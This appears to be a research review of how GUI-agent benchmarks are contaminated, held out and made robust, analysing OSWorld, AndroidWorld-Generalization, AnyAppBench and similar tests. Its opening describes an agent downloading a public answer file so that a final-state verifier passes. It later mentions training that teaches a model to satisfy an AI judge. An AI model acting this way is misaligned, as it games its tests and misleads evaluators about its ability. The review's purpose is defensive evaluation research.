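OSWorld's tasks, verifiers and answer files are public. An agent with internet access could find and download the answer to its current task, and it would pass because the verifier inspects only the final state. Epoch AI describes this possibility in its review of OSWorld and rates the overall risk of contamination as medium, but it knew of no agent that had done this. When the review was written, the best score was almost 70%. More capable agents are better at finding such files, so testers should keep checking the recordings of agents' runs.

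Developers can also train a model on public test material by accident. XLANG Lab publishes recorded runs that include step-by-step solutions to test tasks, and a company that collects agent recordings from the web could include them in its training data.

The available protection depends on the benchmark. Dong and colleagues recommend that testers who host copies of websites block all other internet access. This would work for WebArena, but some OSWorld tasks need live websites. For tasks on the live web, they suggest recording the date of each task and answer so that testers can keep them current. They also warn that companies may reuse logs of their internal tests as training data, which can leak a test that was never public.

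### Why image benchmarks held up better

Machine learning researchers have worried about test-set reuse for decades, but the best-known studies of it were reassuring. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two sets of labelled pictures, following the original procedures as closely as possible. By then, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the original public test images for about ten years.

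Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Models with higher scores on the old images tended to lose less. If reusing the old test images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most tuning. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

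Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Entrants could see their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, and Kaggle used a hidden part for the final ranking. Scores on the two parts mostly agreed, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting (tuning that helps only on the data used for it).

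These studies are good evidence that ordinary competition on a large test set doesn't ruin its rankings. GUI benchmarks differ in two important ways, the first of which is size. The reused ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so a score of 75% has a standard error of 0.2 points, compared with 2.3 points for 361 OSWorld tasks. A selection gain of 2.3 points on OSWorld would shrink to about 0.2 on a set of 50,000.

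The other difference is that ImageNet has over a million separate training images, and researchers regarded training on the test images as cheating. The two studies therefore cover selection and tuning, but not the kind of training that Lu and colleagues did on OSWorld. The classifiers also had no hand-written rules for particular test images, whereas STeP had hand-written rules for WebArena's sites.

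The reassuring result applies to rankings, not absolute scores. ImageNet accuracy fell by more than ten points on new images chosen by nearly the same procedure. If the same happened with OSWorld, the order of the agents might hold, but a buyer could not expect an agent that scored 86% to complete 86% of new tasks.

Of the studies described here, the experiment with 32 trained and 96 untrained tasks measures reuse bias on a GUI benchmark most directly, but it covers only one training run on one small model. To measure the effect of years of tuning by many companies, a team would have to write new OSWorld tasks under the original rules and run existing agents on the old and new tasks. As in Recht and colleagues' study, the new tasks might be harder, so the team would need to check whether heavily tuned agents' scores drop more than those of other agents.

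Such a test would need many new tasks. If an agent's true success rate is about 86%, the difference between its scores on 361 old tasks and 100 new ones has a standard error of 3.9 points. The test could then reliably detect only a bias of about 11 points or more.

### Hidden tasks and limited feedback

Benchmark developers can prevent most of these problems by keeping the test tasks secret. Agent developers submit their agents, and the benchmark's maintainers run them and return only the score, so nobody can write rules for the tasks or train on them. A developer who submits 20 versions can still pick the luckiest, so hidden tests usually come with a limit on submissions. The limit has to be strict to make much difference. With run noise of 1.5 points, lowering the limit from 20 submissions to ten reduces the expected gain from luck only from 2.8 points to 2.3, while a limit of two reduces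 it to 0.8.

Maintainers can also allow more submissions but reveal less about each one. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a method for this in *The Ladder*, a paper from 2015. Applied to a hidden GUI test, it works as follows:

1. The maintainers choose a step size, for example 5 points, and set the developer's displayed score to zero.
2. They run each submitted agent on the hidden tasks and keep the exact score to themselves.
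3. If the exact score is more than 5 points above the displayed score, they round it to the nearest multiple of 5 and display the result.
4. Otherwise, the displayed score stays the same.

Suppose a developer's first agent scores 71%, so the leaderboard displays 70%. A second version scores 73.5%, which is less than 5 points above 70%, so the display doesn't change. A third scores 76.2%, and the display rises to 75%.

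The developer learns almost nothing from small differences, so has little to tune on. Suppose the displayed score is 70% and the developer submits 20 new versions, all with a true success rate of 70% on the hidden tasks. With run noise of 1.5 points, the chance that any of them raises the displayed score is less than 1%. But the method also hides small real improvements: a gain of 2.6 points would usually leave the displayed score unchanged.

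Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described another approach, the reusable holdout, in *Science* in 2015. It requires a public training set and a hidden set of the same kind. When a developer submits a model, a program compares its scores on the two. If they are close, the program returns only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ by more than a threshold, the model probably fits the training data too closely, so the program returns the hidden score with random noise added. Each noisy score uses part of a fixed budget, and the hidden set needs replacing when the budget runs out.

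Both methods have mathematical guarantees that hold even when developers deliberately exploit the feedback, but the guarantees are weak for small test sets. For k submissions and n tasks, the Ladder's possible error is proportional to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 20 submissions and 361 tasks, this expression equals 29 percentage points. The method may work much better in practice, but the guarantee alone is not enough reason to trust a leaderboard of that size to within a few points.

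### What secrecy costs

OSWorld has central testing, but all its tasks are public. To appear on the verified leaderboard, developers have XLANG Lab run their agent and let the lab publish the agent's code, although they can keep the underlying model private. Institutions that the lab trusts may submit their own recordings and monitoring data instead. These rules make it harder to alter tasks or misreport a score, but they don't stop developers from tuning or training an agent on the public tasks beforehand.

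If the tasks were secret, far fewer people could check them for errors. The outside checks that revealed many of OSWorld's faults relied on public tasks and recordings. A developer whose agent was unfairly marked as failing a secret task would see only a lower score. Outsiders would have to trust the maintainers to find such errors.

Hidden GUI tasks are also hard to keep secret. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so testing one sends every instruction and screenshot to its developer. The benchmark's maintainers must then trust the developer not to keep the material or train on it. Maintainers could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but that is practical mainly for models that can be downloaded.

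Maintainers can reduce these drawbacks by publishing some of a benchmark's tasks as examples and for training, keeping the rest hidden, and letting a few independent auditors inspect the hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement. They could also publish hidden tasks after a year or two and replace them with new ones. Outsiders could then audit the old scores, but each replacement would make it harder to compare scores over time. Replacing hand-written tasks would also take a lot of work. For 50 new tasks as long as those in OSWorld 2.0, the two human attempts at each would alone take roughly 160 hours.

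## Holding out instances, templates and applications

Developers can avoid the bias from test-set reuse by testing an agent on held-out material. The material they have to hold out depends on whether they want to claim that the agent can handle new instances, new tasks in the same applications or new applications.

### Four levels of generality

Kapoor and colleagues sort benchmarks into four levels by how general the agent is meant to be. The wider the intended use, the more the held-out material has to differ from the training material.

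| Level | What the agent should be able to do | What to hold out | Benchmarks that do so or plan to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One kind of task under fixed conditions, such as school maths problems | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One kind of task under changing conditions, such as booking a flight after the site changes its layout | Examples that differ from the training ones | 3 of 6 |
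| Domain-general | Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Fully general | Tasks in several fields, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, is the only suitable benchmark at the third level. It holds out two whole subject areas. AlfWorld, a simulated household, does not qualify because its held-out set has new rooms and task instances but the same six types of task as the training set.

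Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level a benchmark's developers meant. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, finds the same ambiguity in studies of agents and recommends that every claim specify its field and type of task. The four levels also leave out some kinds of novelty. Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, test new combinations of simple steps. On a subset of their tasks, agents did much worse with the combined instruction than when a person split it up and gave them one step at a time.

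### The formal version

Gu and colleagues describe held-out tests with a contextual Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in varying situations. An ordinary Markov decision process has four parts:

- S is the set of possible states. For a phone agent, a state is the current screenshot plus all earlier screenshots and actions.
- A is the set of actions, such as tapping a point or typing text.
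- T is the rule that determines the next state after each action.
- R is the reward, which is 1 if the verifier passes the final result and 0 otherwise.

The contextual version adds a context, c, which stays the same throughout an attempt and affects both what the agent sees and how the phone responds. Researchers divide the contexts into a training set and a test set that have no members in common:

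C_train ∩ C_test = ∅

The agent trains only on contexts in C_train. Its score is the average final reward, r_T, over the test contexts, with no further training:

score = E[r_T | c], for c in C_test

This formula is the same at every level, but a context can be a task instance, a template or an application. A test with 48 instances in five applications therefore has 48 contexts if we count instances, but only five if we count applications.

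The model assumes that training and test contexts come from the same distribution. Random seeds come close to meeting this assumption, but apps don't, because nobody can draw them at random from all the apps people use. Gu and colleagues chose their test apps so that the mix of easy and hard tasks would match the training apps.

### How AndroidWorld-Generalization works

AndroidWorld-Generalization, which Gu and colleagues built from AndroidWorld, has a separate test for each of the three meanings of "context". A new seed usually fills a template's blanks with new details, but about a third of AndroidWorld's templates (38 of 116) produce the same instance with every seed. The team dropped these templates because they can't supply separate training and test instances, and this also removed three of the 20 apps.

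For the other 78 templates, the team used 16 seeds to create training instances and three different seeds to create test instances. The 16 seeds gave 1,248 training instances, of which 1,149 remained after the team removed duplicates. The template test excludes three apps that have only one template each and splits the remaining templates within each app roughly 3 to 1. The app test splits the 17 apps into 12 for training and five for testing.

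The starting model was UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a model with about 7 billion parameters that had already learned from recorded GUI use. The team trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task eight times, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 0 or 1. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight)/standard deviation of the eight rewards

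If two of the eight attempts succeed, for example, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that task.

In the matched comparison, each test had its own 500-step training run with the same settings. Each step used two tasks, and each run included about 8,000 attempts in total. The team then repeated the comparison with PPO, an older training algorithm. The table shows the gains over the starting model.

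| Held out | Training set | Test set | Gain with GRPO | Gain with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 1,149 instances of 78 templates in 17 apps | 234 new instances of the same templates | 21.8 points | 17.1 points |
| Templates | 836 instances of 57 templates in 14 apps | 54 instances of 18 other templates in the same apps | 15.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Applications | 905 instances of 62 templates in 12 apps | 48 instances of 16 templates in five other apps | 8.3 points | 8.3 points |

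The paper's abstract reports a gain of 26.1 points on unseen instances, alongside the same 15.7 and 8.3. The 26.1-point gain, from a success rate of 23.0% to 49.1%, comes from a longer run of 2,000 steps that began with easy tasks and added harder ones later. The test for that run also used all 116 templates, including the 38 that the team had left out of training, so the figure mixes new instances with new templates and three new apps.

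Comparing 26.1 with 8.3 makes the drop from new instances to new apps look larger than it was in the matched runs. *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeats this comparison as evidence that success in a familiar app doesn't carry over to an unfamiliar one.

### What the sample sizes support

The GRPO gains amount to 51 more tasks completed out of 234 new instances, eight or nine more out of 54 instances of new templates, and four more out of 48 instances in new apps. Guo and colleagues report that the trained model scored 27.1% on the new apps, or 13 of 48, so the starting model must have completed nine.

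After training, the model completed 51 more of the 234 new instances. This gain is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.001 or less by McNemar's test, regardless of which instances the model completed before and after. The test treats the three instances of each template as independent. They aren't, but only an extreme combination of changed outcomes and correlation within templates would make the gain insignificant.

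The gain on new templates is probably real, though the evidence is weaker. Gu and colleagues found five templates that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, and for each they identified a skill it could have learned from a training template. For example, the model had practised deleting recipes that contain a given ingredient, where searching narrows the list. It later used search to delete three recipes by name, a task it had not practised. If no other template's result changed, the p-value would be 0.0625.

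Chen and colleagues' AndroidWorld experiment provides some support, since a model also improved on untrained templates in familiar apps. But that gain depended on the training method, so developers can't assume such transfer will happen.

The gain on new apps is too small to show that training helped there. McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.125 for a gain of four tasks, and a gain of at least six is needed for significance at the 5% level. If the model's results before and after training differed on 20% of the tasks, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −4 to +21 points. Training might have had no effect on new apps, or it might have helped as much as it did on new instances.

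The 48 instances are also spread unevenly across the five apps: 24 come from the recipe app Broccoli, 12 from a task list app, six from the map app OsmAnd, and three each from a clock and an audio recorder. All four additional successes could have come from Broccoli. When apps have unequal shares w of the test, the variance due to apps is V_app × Σw² instead of V_app/A. Here Σw² is 0.34, so the five apps give about the same precision as three apps with equal shares.

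Even the 13.5-point drop in gain from new instances to new apps is uncertain. If results changed on 30% of the tasks in the first test and 20% in the second, and instances of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the drop has a standard error of about 10 points. Its interval then runs from about −6 to +33 points, before counting any variation between apps.

PPO produced the same gains on new templates and new apps, which makes the pattern less likely to be specific to one training method. But both algorithms started from the same model and used the same test tasks. If Broccoli's tasks are unusually hard to learn, they are hard for both. With PPO, the gap between new instances and new templates also shrinks to 1.4 points, so the study provides little evidence that new templates are much harder than new instances.

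The training curves are better evidence that generalisation is limited. In the template and app tests, success on the training tasks kept rising after success on the held-out tasks had levelled off. Most of the later improvement was therefore specific to the training material. The curves can't show how large the effect is, partly because a single task in the app test changes the score by 2.1 points.

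Some of the drop could have causes other than novelty. The models in the template and app tests trained on fewer templates than the model in the instance test, so they had less variety to learn from. The held-out apps were new to this stage of training, but UI-TARS had already trained on a large collection of GUI recordings that may have included some of them.

A better design could use the same benchmark but divide its 17 apps into four groups and train four models, each without one of the groups, then test each model on the apps it had missed. Every app would be unseen in one test, so the results would cover all 234 instances instead of 48. Researchers could compare these results, task by task, with those of a model trained on every app. Under similar assumptions to those above, this comparison could reliably detect a difference of roughly 12 to 14 points, about as large as the one in the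 original study. The four runs would together take about as many GPU hours as the single longer run, based on the paper's figure of 480 GPU hours for 2,000 steps.

### Letting the agent practise in a new app

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a little training on an unfamiliar app helps. They created eight new instances for each of the five test apps and trained the already trained model for 50 more steps. Training one model on all five apps raised the score by 6.3 points, and training a separate model for each app raised it by 10.4. These gains amount to three and five tasks, so neither is statistically significant, and the separate models solved two more tasks than the single model.

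Because the practice and test instances come from the same 16 templates, the test after practice measures generalisation to new instances, even though its name still refers to unseen apps. If an agent practises adding recipes, the test measures how well it adds other recipes, but not whether it can now plan a week of meals in the same app.

To address the second question, Guo and colleagues built AndroidWorld Plus, which has 25 apps and 191 templates. They trained a model on 12 apps, let it practise on 60 templates in the other 13, and tested it on 35 different templates in those 13 apps, with three instances each. Further reinforcement learning raised the score only from 38.6% to 40.0%, a gain of between one and two tasks. Their full method, which also has the agent keep written notes on procedures, mistakes and ways to check its work, reached 52.9%.

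Most of that larger gain came from apps in familiar categories. In six apps whose Google Play category also occurred in the training set, the score rose from 47.2% to 70.4%. In seven apps from new categories, it rose from 29.4% to 34.3%. With only about 50 test tasks in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to report how unseen apps relate to the training apps. For example, an agent trained on a recipe app but no banking apps may find a new recipe app much easier than a banking app, although both are unseen.

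Guo and colleagues also ran their method on the original 48 instances, where it averaged 45.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. That is 7.5 points above Gu and colleagues' best result, but the lead amounts to fewer than four tasks. As more researchers develop and compare methods on these 48 public instances, the held-out set will itself become a reused test set.

### Tests with more apps or websites

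Other GUI studies with a true split by application find that training helps at least somewhat in unfamiliar software. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) ran by far the largest such test. They collected almost 300,000 web tasks, set aside 1,167 for testing, each on a different website, and removed every training task on those sites. They chose this over holding out an existing benchmark because many benchmarks use the same websites.

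Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of similar size to UI-TARS-7B, from 26.2% to 42.9%, a gain of about 195 tasks. The 95% interval for the final score is only about 40% to 46%. Every test task comes from a different site, so no single site can dominate the result. The team compared prompts and training settings on the test set, but with this many tasks, picking the best-scoring of ten equally good variants would add only about one percentage point.

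The main doubt is that, in most cases, GPT-4o judged success both during training and in the test, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o accepts. Gu and colleagues measured this risk on easy AndroidWorld tasks. They trained one model with AndroidWorld's own verifiers and another with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, then tested both with those verifiers. The first model gained 26.2 points and the second gained 11.5. Gemini overestimated the success rate by about 10 points early in training and about 20 points later. Bai and colleagues compared their judge with human judgements on 80 recorded attempts and gave it detailed criteria for each task, which reduces the problem but can't rule it out.

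Bai and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the small gain on AndroidWorld's five unseen apps, because the interval for that gain includes 16.7 points. Training on more than 127,000 websites may also teach an agent habits that work almost anywhere, such as using a site's search box, while 12 phone apps offer far less variety. But Bai and colleagues didn't run a matching test on familiar websites, so their study can't show how much of the benefit of training is lost on new ones.

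In *UI-Mem*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size with a memory of earlier procedures and mistakes, and tested it on five apps from the AndroidLab benchmark that were absent from its training. Even without the memory, it did at least as well as the untrained model in all five. This agrees with the web result, but it is weak evidence because AndroidLab has only about 15 tasks per app (138 tasks in nine apps), and even a clear improvement in all five apps would have a p-value of 0.0625 if each app counted as one example.

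How researchers split the tasks can also distort the comparison. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) divides the 256 test tasks of MobileGym, another phone benchmark, into 128 for training and 128 for testing. The researchers kept only the 83 training tasks that an expert agent could complete, but kept all the test tasks. If the test half contains a similar share of tasks that the expert can't complete, the trained agent will score lower on it even if it generalises perfectly. Filtering both halves the same way would remove this bias.

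All of these experiments use small models whose later training the researchers controlled. People outside the companies that develop the leading agents don't know which apps and tasks those agents were trained on, so they can't create a held-out set by splitting an existing benchmark. They need tasks or apps that the developers could not have used, such as ones created after training ended.

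## The same task in a different or altered application

In Gu and colleagues' test, the held-out apps came with their own tasks, so a low score in the recipe app Broccoli could mean either that the app was unfamiliar to the agent or that recipe tasks are hard. Other researchers keep the goal fixed and change only the software. "Set an alarm for 6 pm" means the same in every clock app, so if an agent can do it in one clock app but not in another, its trouble is with the second app rather than the task.

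As a rough approximation, three things add up to an agent's success rate on a task:

success rate = skill at the task + ease of the app + familiarity with the app

An agent's score on a task in a single app depends on its skill at the task, how easy the app is to use, and how familiar the agent is with the app. Comparing its scores on the same task in two apps cancels out skill at the task, so the remaining gap reflects differences in ease and familiarity combined.

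### How AnyAppBench works

Tran and colleagues built AnyAppBench on AndroidWorld's software. It has ten task templates for each of ten app categories: to-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars, text messages, file managers, maps, contacts and clocks. Each template runs in every app of its category, which gives 520 task-app pairs across 52 apps. Eleven of the apps come from AndroidWorld and 41 are new. The team took 48 of the 100 templates from AndroidWorld's tasks and wrote the other 52.

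The team kept a pair only if it met four conditions:

- The app supports the same goal.
- A verifier can check the same final result.
- The set-up, the agent's run and the check all work from start to finish.
- A person can complete the task using only the six basic actions that agents have, such as tapping, swiping and typing.

Every pair of task and app needs its own verifier, because apps store alarms or contacts in different ways. The team fixed the list of apps before testing any agent.

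Thirteen agents attempted each pair three times. Eleven worked from the instruction alone, and the other two combined a large planning model with a separate model that finds where to tap. With every app weighted equally, the 11 instruction-only agents completed 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a drop of 11.4 percentage points and a relative drop of nearly 30%. The table shows some results on the tasks from AndroidWorld.

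| Agent | Original apps | New apps | Change | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | −29.0 points | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | −18.6 points | 31% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | −25.3 points | 47% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5% | 28.8% | −13.7 points | 32% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 25.1% | 22.5% | −2.6 points | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 17.7% | −3.0 points | 14% |

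Gemini-3.1-Pro lost the most points, partly because it had scored highest in the original apps. UI Voyager-4B, a small model trained for GUI work, lost a larger share of its original score.

Agents performed very differently in apps with the same function. On the two contact tasks from AndroidWorld, the 13 agents averaged 84.6% in Google Contacts, 62.8% in Simple Contacts Pro SE and 9.0% in Connect You. In one example, GPT-5.1 had to create a contact and mark it as a favourite. It succeeded in Google Contacts. In Right Contact, it entered the name and number but never finished saving them.

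### Giving agents a list of sub-goals

An agent might fail in a new app because it hasn't identified the steps the task requires. To test this, Tran and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro write a short list of sub-goals for each task. They gave Gemini only the instruction, so the list didn't refer to any app's buttons or menus. Five smaller agents then attempted the tasks with and without the list.

The lists made little difference. The success rate rose from 37.8% to 40.9% for text messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks, and fell from 18.3% to 14.8% for the other five categories. Across all 5,165 pairs of runs, 402 failures became successes and 431 successes became failures. Some of these changes must be ordinary variation between runs.

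The lists didn't close the gap between original and new apps either. In the five categories where the lists helped, the gap went from 14.9 to 18.8 points, although the 95% interval for that change runs from −4.4 to +13.1. These five agents don't seem to lack a general plan. They may be unable to find the right controls in an unfamiliar layout, as the paper suggests, but a list can also be wrong or fit an app badly. The paper's labels for the causes of failure don't show which explanation is right, because its two AI judges gave the same label to only 25.9% of the failures that both reviewed.

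### Unfamiliar apps or harder apps

The 11.4-point drop measures familiarity only if the original and new apps are equally easy to use. The human check doesn't establish this, because an app can pass whether a task takes four taps or 20. Each template also has the same step limit in every app, so an agent has less room for mistakes in an app that needs more steps.

The new apps may be harder on average because of how they were chosen. Tran and colleagues looked for varied interfaces and dropped apps that closely resembled others. That suits a test of adaptability, but a user who switches to a popular alternative may find a more conventional design than these 41 apps have.

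Faults in the tests could also lower scores in new apps. People reviewed 559 failed runs and found signs of a problem with the app, the emulator, the network or the verifier in 62 of them (11%). The paper doesn't include a separate audit of the verifiers.

Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.1 failed all 30 of their attempts in a clock app called Chrono, while each of the nine other instruction-only agents succeeded in at least half. When a separate model chose where to tap, the two models completed most of the Chrono tasks. They may have been unable to tap the right spots on Chrono's screen, or a technical fault may have spoiled their runs. These failures change the overall average by less than a point, but they add to the apparent losses of the strongest models.

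If agents had memorised AndroidWorld's tasks, their scores would have dropped more on the 48 templates from AndroidWorld than on the 52 new ones. The average drops were similar, at 13.3 and 13.8 points, which the paper presents as evidence that the change of app causes the drop. Similar drops fit that explanation, but they would also occur if the new apps were harder in general. The comparison is also unreliable because the paper's two lists of AndroidWorld templates disagree in four categories. For example, UI Voyager-4B appears to lose 25.3 points on the old templates and 4.1 on the new ones, but its results for the individual apps give similar drops for both.

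A crossed experiment could separate familiarity from ease. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the note-taking app Markor and another on its rival Joplin, then test both copies in both apps. Suppose these are the results:

| | Tested in Markor | Tested in Joplin |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Markor | 80% | 55% |
| Trained on Joplin | 65% | 70% |

The copy trained on Markor scores 25 points lower on Joplin than on Markor. Within each app, the copy trained on that app scores 15 points higher than the other copy, so familiarity accounts for 15 points of the drop and Joplin's greater difficulty accounts for the other 10. AnyAppBench doesn't allow this comparison, because the agents' training apps are mostly unknown and may include some of the new apps.

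### What resampling the apps does to the interval

Tran and colleagues report a 95% interval of 9.1 to 14.1 points for the drop. They computed it by resampling cells, each containing one agent's results on one template in one app. Google Contacts alone supplies 110 cells (11 agents times ten templates), all from the same interface. The interval is reasonable for these 52 apps, but a claim about apps in general requires resampling whole apps, as in a cluster bootstrap, and there are only 11 original apps.

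The published results for each app are detailed enough for a rough estimate. The table and the intervals after it are new calculations, not figures from the paper. They average the results of the 11 instruction-only agents and compare apps within a category, because some categories are easier than others in every app.

| Category | Original apps | New apps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 65% | 24% | −41 |
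| Clocks | 82% | 49% | −33 |
| To-do lists | 41% | 25% | −16 |
| Music | 29% | 16% | −14 |
| Finance | 31% | 19% | −12 |
| Calendars | 28% | 17% | −11 |
| Text messages | 71% | 60% | −10 |
| Notes | 31% | 24% | −7 |
| File managers | 39% | 37% | −2 |
| Maps | 32% | 35% | +3 |

The average change is −14 points. Treating the ten categories as ten independent examples gives a 95% interval of −24 to −5 points, almost four times as wide as the published one. Resampling apps without regard to category would give an even wider interval, about 12 to 14 points on each side.

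Contacts and clocks account for half of the total drop, and the result for clocks depends on which app counts as the original. The paper's list of apps gives "Clock" as the original, but its table of sub-goal results marks "Google Clock". The calculation above uses Google Clock because it better matches the published gap for the five categories that include clocks. With "Clock" as the original, the average drop is 8 points and the interval runs from −20 to +3. Neither choice exactly reproduces the published averages of 38.7% and 27.3%.

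With Google Clock as the original, success fell in nine of the ten categories. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. These agents therefore probably do worse in apps like the 41 new ones, but the size of the loss is much less certain than the published interval suggests.

### Changing how one app looks and what it contains

Two clock apps can differ in layout, wording and number of steps all at once. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead uses altered copies of the same apps. Its calendar, messenger, map, to-do list, shop and code editor read their colours, fonts and text from settings files, so a tester can produce thousands of versions. Seven agents attempted 15 simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs.

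The tests used eight versions. One was the default, and three changed the appearance by using a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a font that imitates handwriting. The other four changed the content by using long, misleading or adversarial descriptions, or German text. An adversarial description might be a banner stating that the task is already complete. The verifier compared the app's whole final state with the target state, so a run that also made an unwanted change counted as a failure.

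According to the paper, success rates for many agents varied by more than 50% between versions. Kimi-VL-3B had the widest range, from 63% in its best version to 4% in its worst. Both figures exclude tasks it failed in all eight versions. Over all 15 tasks, it completed 21% in the default version. The table gives average success over all tasks for six agents when only the appearance changed.

| Agent | Default | Black and white | Handwriting font | Dark theme |
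|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 77% | 76% | 69% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 42% | 43% | 5% |
| Kimi-VL-3B | 21% | 29% | 23% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

The clearest result is UI-TARS's fall to 5% with the dark theme. The theme changes neither the goal nor the steps, so longer procedures can't explain the fall. UI-TARS receives only the screenshot, while the others in the table also receive a text outline of the page, so they depend less on colours. Changing the apps' appearance made only a few points' difference for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

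German text and adversarial descriptions hurt Kimi-VL most. It opened the requested page in 93% of attempts in the default version and in none in the German one. Qwen2.5-VL, however, did better at the same task in an altered version, succeeding 6% of the time in the default version and 100% of the time with misleading descriptions. An agent's score on one fixed version can therefore be unusually low or unusually high.

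The largest swings in success rate on single tasks are weak evidence, because each task had few attempts in each version. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, forwarded a message in 20% of attempts with the dark theme and 100% with long descriptions. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success in all eight versions and gets ten attempts in each. By luck alone, its success rates in its best and worst versions will differ by about 45 percentage points on average.

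Other studies disturb the software while the agent is working. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupts tasks in seven popular Android apps with permission requests, battery warnings and crashes. In an initial test of two agents, the success rate of the more affected one fell from 60% to 27%. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tests seven agents on the same tasks with and without disturbances, of which it uses 42 kinds, and reports consistently lower success with them. These tests keep the app and the goal the same, but an interruption can add steps. For instance, if an agent refuses a navigation app's request for the phone's location, *D-GARA* closes the app. Part of the drop in success is therefore due to extra difficulty that a person would also face.

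Tests that use temporary interruptions also miss lasting differences between users, such as whether a calendar is nearly empty or full of recurring meetings. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) tests the same task in apps that contain different users' records, and criticises earlier robustness tests for concentrating on artificial or short-lived changes.

### New task sets with lower scores

Some researchers test generalisation by writing new tasks and comparing the scores with those on an older benchmark. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this for web agents. The older benchmark was WebVoyager, which covers 15 websites and on which developers had reported success rates close to 90%. The new one, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. OpenAI's Operator scored highest of the six agents tested, with 61%. Three others did no better than SeeAct,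 a simple agent from early 2024 that was also among the six.

The Online-Mind2Web tasks are harder than WebVoyager's, so Operator's fall from nearly 90% to 61% may not be a failure to generalise. Xue and colleagues showed the difference in difficulty with a simple agent that types a query into Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. On samples of 100 tasks from each benchmark, it solved 51% of the WebVoyager tasks and 22% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Nobody had tuned this agent on WebVoyager, so its 29-point drop reflects a difference between the tasks. Operator's drop is about the same size, so difficulty could explain nearly all of it, though this isn't proven, because a strong agent may find different tasks hard.

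The rules and the scoring changed too. The six agents started on the right website and were told not to use Google Search, which rules out a shortcut that works for many WebVoyager tasks. People judged the agents' results, whereas WebVoyager's method uses an AI judge that often disagrees with people. A lenient judge could have inflated the old scores even if the agents' developers did no tuning.

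Later results on Online-Mind2Web show how much test conditions can matter. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 test runs with 12 models in two harnesses. The best score is 42.3%, for GPT-5 in SeeAct, which is almost 19 points below Operator's score on the same benchmark, although GPT-5 is the newer model. A drop of that size between two benchmarks could therefore come from the harness or the scoring.

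Online-Mind2Web is still a better basis than WebVoyager for claims about unfamiliar websites. If an agent's true success rate has a standard deviation of 15 points between sites, the choice of sites alone gives a standard error of about 3.9 points with WebVoyager's 15 sites and 1.3 points with Online-Mind2Web's 136, assuming equal numbers of tasks per site. The Online-Mind2Web score has this advantage even without a comparison to the WebVoyager score.

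The same problem affects OSWorld-Pro, a desktop benchmark from Nvidia. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of the benchmark's 305 tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. If the two sets of tasks are independent random samples, the 95% interval for this 7.7-point drop is about 1.5 to 14 points. The score of MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, fell much further, from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro.

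The new tasks are much longer. They involve 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and an average of 9.2 sub-goals that the agent has to complete in order. Small differences in reliability grow quickly over such a sequence. If the chance of completing each sub-goal is q, and each outcome is independent, then

success rate ≈ q^9.2

An agent with a success rate q of 97.0% on each sub-goal completes about 76% of tasks, and one with q = 87.4% completes about 29%. A difference of less than ten points in q would be enough to produce the large gap between Opus 5 and MiniMax M3, even if both were equally familiar with all the software.

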